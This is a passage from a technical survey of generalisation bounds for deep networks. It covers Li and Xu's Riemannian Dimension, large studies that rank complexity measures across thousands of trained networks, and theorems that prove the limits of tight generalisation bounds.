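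The cost of the subspace is roughly the layer's input width dₗ₋₁ times the effective dimension, and the cost of the weights is the output width dₗ times the effective dimension. Adding these costs over all layers gives the Riemannian Dimension,

Σ [(dₗ + dₗ₋₁)·d_eff(Aₗ) + ln dₗ₋₁ + ln n].

The name comes from Riemannian geometry, in which the rule for measuring distance varies from point to point. Here the Gram matrices at each weight setting define that rule.

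The product of spectral norms, which made the earlier norm bounds so large, affects only the size of the eigenvalues here. In the earlier example of ten layers with a spectral norm of 3, the product is 59,049, and its square multiplies the eigenvalues. If each eigenvalue is 1/e times the previous one, this increases the effective rank by only about 22. But if the eigenvalues barely decrease, the same factor can raise the effective rank to the full width of the layer.

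The effective dimension can also exceed the number of weights. If the layer in the table has ten outputs, it contributes 16 × 8.8, or about 140, at ε = 0.1, although it has only 60 weights. Each direction counted adds at least ½ ln 4, or 0.69, to the effective dimension. A layer with as many inputs as outputs therefore contributes more than its number of weights whenever its effective rank exceeds about 72% of its width.

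### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Li and Xu calculated the Riemannian Dimension for seven fully connected networks trained on MNIST and six ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In each MNIST network, the first two hidden layers had 2,048 units, and the other seven hidden layers shared a single width, which ranged from 64 to 4,096 across the networks. For each network, they searched for the radius that minimised the one-shot bound. The table shows seven of the 13 networks and includes √(dimension/n) as a rough value of the bound without its constants.

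| Network | Parameters | Riemannian Dimension | √(dimension/n) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 33 | 0.0205 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 8.4 million | 53.2 million | 30 | 0.0186 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48.0 million | 28 | 0.0210 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13 | 0.0752 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.46 million | 10.0 million | 14 | 0.0695 |
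| ResNet-56 | 0.85 million | 5.2 million | 10 | 0.0637 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 7 | 0.0576 |

The Riemannian Dimension fell by a quarter as the MNIST networks became wider. It fell by about 70% from ResNet-20 to ResNet-110, despite a small rise at ResNet-32. VC dimension and parameter counts increase as networks grow, so this is an advance over measures of the whole class. Li and Xu conclude that larger networks learn simpler functions, and that the Riemannian Dimension explains why adding parameters does not cause overfitting.

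The bounds are still vacuous, at roughly 28 and 7 for the largest networks. The radius already minimises the bound, so changing it would not help. If its dimension did not change, the widest MNIST network would need 120 billion images for √(dimension/n) to fall to 0.02, about the size of its measured gap.

The Riemannian Dimension also exceeds the number of parameters in 12 of the 13 networks, all but the widest MNIST network. In Li and Xu's figures, the VC dimension is 8 times the Riemannian Dimension for ResNet-20, 14 to 440 times for the MNIST networks, and 1,050 times for ResNet-110. They describe their measure as about 1,000 times smaller than the VC dimension, but the ratio reaches that size only for ResNet-110.

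On MNIST, the Riemannian Dimension does not predict which networks generalise better. The generalisation gap varied between 0.016 and 0.0215 with no clear trend, and its rank correlation with the dimension across the seven networks is −0.07. For the six ResNets the correlation is 0.89, but the number of layers alone ranks their gaps slightly better, with a correlation of −0.94. Because these six networks differ only in depth, we cannot tell from them whether the dimension adds any information.

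### Does feature learning explain the fall?

Li and Xu attribute the falling dimension to feature compression, in which the features of larger networks occupy fewer directions. The later layers do have very low effective ranks. In the widest MNIST network, the last two hidden layers with a reported rank of 12 have 4,096 units each. However, most of the later layers in the narrowest network already had ranks between 13 and 23, so the ranks changed little with width.

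The total effective rank of the MNIST networks fell by 1,062 from the narrowest to the widest, with 1,039 of that drop in the second hidden layer, which always has 2,048 units. But the next layer grew from 64 to 4,096 units, and the formula multiplies the rank by the sum of the two widths. Adding these products across all layers gives 14.8 million for the narrowest network and 17.7 million for the widest, so the ranks and widths alone would have made the dimension rise. It fell because the eigenvalues that counted were closer to the threshold, which depends on the size of the weights and the chosen radius as well as on the features.

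The effective rank of the input images was 384 for ResNet-20, 17 for ResNet-44 and zero for ResNet-56 and deeper networks. All six ResNets trained on the same images, so these differences must come from changes in the later layers' estimated magnification and the chosen radius, not from feature learning.

One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard size after every convolution. Shrinking the weights before this step leaves the network's predictions almost unchanged but reduces the product of spectral norms. Li and Xu's calculation treated each ResNet as a plain fully connected network. If it left out the rescaling, weight decay could lower the computed dimension without making the network simpler.

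The values for the smaller ResNets are also uncertain. To save memory, Li and Xu estimated the large Gram matrices from random projections with one eighth as many dimensions. The reported ranks of ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 are exactly one eighth of the layer sizes (for example, 2,048 out of 16,384), which is the highest value the method can return. The true ranks may be higher, in which case the real fall with depth is larger than reported.

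During training, the effective ranks and the Riemannian Dimension rose briefly and then fell sharply, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Li and Xu interpret this fall as an implicit bias of stochastic gradient descent toward networks of low dimension. But all the runs used weight decay, which directly reduces the norms in the formula. The experiments also varied only the architecture and training time. Training on random labels would be a more direct test, because the dimension would have to be much larger with random labels.

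If training does not favour low dimension by itself, one could add the complexity to the training loss as a penalty. Li and Xu prove that the minimiser of this sum has excess risk of order at most √(d(f*)/n), where f* is the best hypothesis in the class. Koltchinskii's penalties are similar but apply to whole classes instead of individual functions.

### What the training sample cannot show

The computed values are not yet guaranteed bounds, even when they are large. The factor Mₗ has to cover every weight setting in the neighbourhood of the trained network, but Li and Xu replaced it with the product of the later layers' spectral norms at the trained weights. This product is usually a large overestimate at those weights, but nearby weights can have larger norms, so it may not be valid for the whole neighbourhood. Neural network verification software can calculate much smaller local factors,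 which might both tighten the bound and justify it.

A more serious gap concerns the features. The theorem that Li and Xu prove without further conditions uses the Gram matrix of the features on the training sample plus the corresponding matrix for new data, which is unknown. A second theorem uses only the training features, but it assumes a condition that they call subspace isomorphism. It has two parts:

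- In the directions that the effective rank counts, the features on new data are at most a constant factor larger than on the training sample.
- In all other directions, the features on new data stay below a constant multiple of the threshold.

The experiments use only the training features, so they rely on this condition. Li and Xu present its proof as an open problem.

As stated, the condition is very demanding, because it must hold for every weight setting in a large ball and at every radius up to a fixed limit. Suppose one setting has a hidden unit that is off for every training image but on for some new ones. The training features have no component in that unit's direction, so the effective rank does not include it, while the features on new data have a fixed positive size there. Because the threshold shrinks toward zero with the radius, the second part of the condition fails at a small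 enough radius, unless the unit has no effect on the later layers. Large networks can easily contain such units, so a proof will probably have to restrict the weight settings or the radii.

It would be easier to check the condition only for the trained network, at the chosen radius. But this would require images that were not in the training set, and those images could be used to measure the network's error directly.

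## Testing complexity measures and proving their limits

Test images can show how well a network generalises but not why, so researchers still want a complexity measure, computed from the training data, that explains the differences between networks. Most proposals come with evidence from only a few networks, such as the 13 that Li and Xu trained. Large experiments and impossibility theorems examine many measures at once. The experiments check whether a measure correctly ranks thousands of networks by how well they generalise, and the theorems show how closely any bound of a given kind can follow the true error.

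### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Each setting had three values, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repetitions and a run on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

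Training stopped when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. If it had stopped after a fixed number of steps instead, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss would have predicted much of the generalization gap.

The main score is Kendall's τ. It is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. A random ranking therefore scores about 0.

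A measure can have a good τ even if it tracks only one setting. In these experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and ranked networks of equal depth at random would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and then averages over the seven settings. The depth measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
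| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Variance of the final gradients | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

VC dimension did worse than chance at predicting the generalisation gap because it grows with depth, and deeper networks had smaller gaps. The spectral bound did worse still, although a similar quantity had tracked the gap during the training of a single AlexNet. This is partly because more dropout usually reduces the gap, but it increased the spectral bound and the distance from the initial weights. A small distance may still give a valid bound, but it does not explain why some of these networks generalised better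 than others.

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change. The worst-case version uses the most harmful change, and the PAC-Bayes version averages over random ones. The best measure in the table is the inverse of the largest change, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error below 10%. Its Ψ was higher than that of the true gap plus random noise of about two percentage points. But its τ was only 0.148 when dropout alone varied, compared with 0.824 when depth alone varied.

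Jiang and colleagues also tried to separate explanation from coincidence by holding up to two settings fixed. In the least favourable case, knowing which of two networks had the higher relative sharpness removed about 5% of the uncertainty about which had the larger gap. The same comparison using the noisy version of the true gap removed 16%.

### Averages and worst cases

A complexity measure's average error can hide a consistent failure. If a measure is right in 99 kinds of comparison and always wrong in one, its average error is 1%, but that one kind is a clear counterexample to it as a theory of generalisation. A Ψ of 0.516 means that a measure ranks about 24% of pairs wrongly, ignoring ties, but those mistakes could be scattered across many kinds of comparison or concentrated in a few.

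In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) judged each complexity measure by its worst result in any environment. An environment is a pair of configurations that differ in one setting, such as a depth of 3 and a depth of 4. They trained ten networks with each configuration and compared all 100 pairs of networks across the two configurations. The sign-error is the share of these pairs that a measure ranks wrongly, with more weight on pairs whose generalization gaps clearly differ. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error in any environment. They discarded environments where noise could account for the differences in the gap, which left only 328 of the 4,000 environments in which width differed.

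The study covered 24 measures and 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure got every comparison wrong in at least one environment. By this strict worst-case standard, all 24 do worse than a coin flip, which has a sign-error of one half in every environment.

The failures depended on the setting. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data reduces the generalization gap, but some norm-based measures grew with sample size, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments. Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. One PAC-Bayes measure predicted the effect of increasing depth from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. All the measures had a robust sign-error close to 1 when width changed.

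In the 2020 study, as in the 2019 one, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness did well on average and spectral measures did badly. But on CIFAR-10 no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip, although Jiang and colleagues had found several that predicted it well. Most networks in the 2019 study used dropout and none in the 2020 study did, so a measure's score depends partly on which networks researchers train.

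Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict the generalization gap without causing it. A support vector machine finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The vector's length can predict the error because classes that lie close together require a longer vector. But doubling the vector after training changes its length without changing the machine's predictions, so the length is informative only when the weights come from that training rule.

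### Retests in 2025 and 2026

In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) argue that many measures are fragile, meaning that small changes in training can greatly change the measure while hardly affecting the test error. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images. The path norm, one of the more reliable measures in both earlier studies, behaved very differently under three ordinary choices of optimiser and learning rate.

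| Optimiser and learning rate | Typical path norm for small samples | Trend with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | 0.1 | no steady trend |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by a factor of 10,000 |

They also proved that, in networks whose normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step. One uses a constant learning rate, and the other an exponentially growing rate with matching weight decay. The weights become far larger under the second schedule, so any measure that depends on their scale changes while the test error stays the same.

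Stability alone does not make a measure useful. Parameter counts were almost perfectly stable in this study, yet they ranked networks badly in 2019. The standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. A bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the data put the three datasets in the right order and fell with the error as the sample grew. Zhang and Louis computed that probability with a Gaussian process approximation, so the bound cannot reflect the optimiser or the features a network learns.

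In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested complexity measures on CIFAR-10 and on versions of its test set with degraded or perturbed images. In one experiment, they used each measure to try to pick the network with the smallest gap between its training accuracy and its accuracy on the altered images. A score of 0 means the chosen network was the best available, and a score of 1 means it was the worst.

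| Method of choosing | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Accuracy on unaltered validation images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |

Sharpness again did well, but its interval overlaps that of ordinary validation accuracy, which requires no theory of generalisation. The measures' reliability also varied with the setting, as in 2020. In one of the three architectures, many measures ranked networks no better than chance when the learning rate varied, but did better when weight decay varied.

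Some measures may fail because they combine two quantities into one number. In 2019, fixed formulas that combined sharpness with the norm of the weights had Ψ scores of 0.360 and 0.398. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep sharpness and complexity separate. They predict that one network will have a smaller generalization gap than another only if it is lower in both, and then count how often its gap is actually larger.

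Of the 16 combinations of sharpness and complexity measures tested, the suitable ones worked well across various architectures, optimisers and datasets. Measuring sharpness with larger changes to the weights often helped a lot, and complexity was more reliable when computed from a network's outputs than from its weights. But the method makes no prediction when sharpness and complexity disagree, so a low error rate may cover only some of the pairs.

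### Correlation and tightness

These experiments test rankings rather than guarantees. Suppose three networks have the gaps below, and two theorems give valid upper bounds on those gaps.

| Network | True gap | Bound A | Bound B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 800 | 0.09 |

Bound A ranks the networks in the correct order (τ = 1), but it is vacuous. Bound B is never more than 0.09 above the true gap, but it ranks the networks in reverse order (τ = −1). Dividing bound A by 10,000 would give the exact gaps, but we know that divisor only because we measured these gaps on test data, and it isn't guaranteed to work for a fourth network.

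Both cases occur in practice. The Riemannian Dimension correlated well with the gap across six ResNets but gave vacuous bounds. Zhang and Louis found the opposite problem in the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which are among the tightest for image classifiers. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the divergence from the prior stayed almost constant as the training set grew. The bounds followed the test error mainly because the compressed network's training error was large and close to its test error. The bounds are valid, but their complexity term gives little information about how difficulty changes with the amount of data.

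### Why some bounds must be loose

In 2023 Gastpar and three colleagues asked whether better proofs could ever make such bounds tight. They call a bound tight if, with high probability, it is close to the expected loss, and uniformly tight if this is true for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

A tight bound on the expected loss is also a good estimate of it. Conversely, if an estimate is within ε of the expected loss, adding ε to it gives a bound that is at most 2ε too high. Asking whether a tight bound exists is therefore the same as asking whether any formula can estimate a trained network's error from a given set of inputs.

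*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* proves that the training set, the learned hypothesis and the hypothesis class are not enough to estimate the true error rate reliably. If the class has a large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 training examples, no estimator can be reliably within about 1/8 of the true error rate for every algorithm and distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 argument concerned only uniform convergence, whereas this theorem covers any estimator that uses only these three inputs.

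1. Take 1,000 images that the class can label in every possible way, and choose their true labels by coin flips. Draw 500 training examples from them, so that at least 500 images remain unseen.
2. The first algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same hypothesis, which happens to be the true labelling. Its error rate is zero.
3. The second algorithm fits the training labels and flips a coin for every other image. It is wrong on about half of the unseen images, so its error rate is about 25% or more.
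4. In both cases, the estimator receives a training set and a hypothesis that fits it perfectly and labels the unseen images at random. These inputs have exactly the same distribution, so the estimator cannot distinguish the two algorithms.
5. No single estimate can be less than 12.5 percentage points from both 0% and 25%.

Bartlett and Long's proof also used two problems that lead to the same learned weights. In one problem the algorithm has a bias that matches the true labels, and in the other it has no useful bias, but the learned hypothesis is not enough to tell which is which.

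The theorem shows that a bound which is valid in every case must be loose in some cases. A PAC-Bayes bound, for example, is loose when the true labels follow a function with a very low prior probability and the network learns exactly that function. The theorem does not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Most of the labellings in the proof are random, unlike the labels of real photographs.

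### Knowing the algorithm

An estimator that also receives a full description of the algorithm can handle this example. The first algorithm always outputs the same function, so its training error is a good estimate of its true error. The 2023 paper proves that another obstacle remains for algorithms that learn some kinds of functions well.

Suppose each input has 20 bits, and the label indicates whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Such a function is called a parity, and any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs. An algorithm sees a sample of ten examples and outputs a parity of the first ten bits whenever one fits. For about 29% of samples, exactly one such parity fits, whatever the labels are.

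The algorithm's answer is correct if the hidden subset lies within the first ten bits, and wrong on half of all inputs otherwise. The sample looks the same in both cases, so even someone who knows how the algorithm works cannot tell whether its error is 0 or 1/2. For algorithms with this kind of bias, the paper proves that no estimator is guaranteed to come within 0.25 of the true error more than 86% of the time. With 11 possible labels, no estimator is guaranteed to come within about 0.45 more than about 60% of the time, while a coin flip between the two possible error rates succeeds half the time.

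An algorithm therefore cannot always both learn its preferred functions and reveal when it has failed. This result has some relevance to networks, because they can represent parities, and gradient descent can learn suitable sets of parities with certain architectures. But *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) notes that the trade-off is specific to algorithms that learn parities or linear functions over finite fields, which are similar to parities but have more labels.

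In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues study the question for a chosen family of distributions. They draw a distribution at random from the family, then draw a sample from that distribution. They call an algorithm estimable on average if some function of the sample is, with high probability, close to the algorithm's true error.

*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) summarises their answer: tight bounds exist if and only if the expected loss has a small variance given the sample. This variance reflects our uncertainty about which distribution produced the sample. The estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average loss over the possible distributions, and that error equals the variance. If the two cases in the parity example are equally likely, the best estimate is 0.25, which is off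 by 0.25 in both cases, so the variance is 0.0625.

Gastpar and colleagues also prove that algorithms with sufficiently stable losses have tight bounds, and that certain biases rule out tight bounds by making an algorithm unstable. Stability helps because we can hold out a few examples as a test set if training without them hardly changes the loss. The parity algorithm is highly unstable because, when exactly one parity fits the sample, changing a single label leads to a different parity, which disagrees with the old one on half of all inputs.

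### Requirements for measuring the effective space

The effective hypothesis space depends on both the training procedure and the kind of data. The theorems show how a bound fails in the overparameterised setting when it leaves out one or both.

| Information the bound uses | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class, training set and learned hypothesis | VC dimension, spectral and path norms, many sharpness measures | cannot be uniformly tight |
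| The same, plus the algorithm | stability bounds, topological measures of the training path | cannot be tight for every distribution if the algorithm learns certain sets of functions |
| The same, plus a restricted family of distributions | the Gaussian-width bound for linear regression | can be tight |

The 2023 paper acknowledges that researchers may disagree about which published bounds belong in the first row. It recommends that anyone proposing a new bound for overparameterised models either state the distributions for which the bound should be tight or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the problematic cases. The computed version of the Riemannian Dimension already relies on a data assumption called subspace isomorphism.

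A held-out test set avoids these limits because it contains examples that the algorithm did not use. The theorems also do not rule out a measure that correctly ranks the networks people train, even if it is far from the true error or fails on parities and random labellings. Even ranking proved difficult in the experiments on two image datasets, where changing the learning rate or adding a layer could reverse the order.
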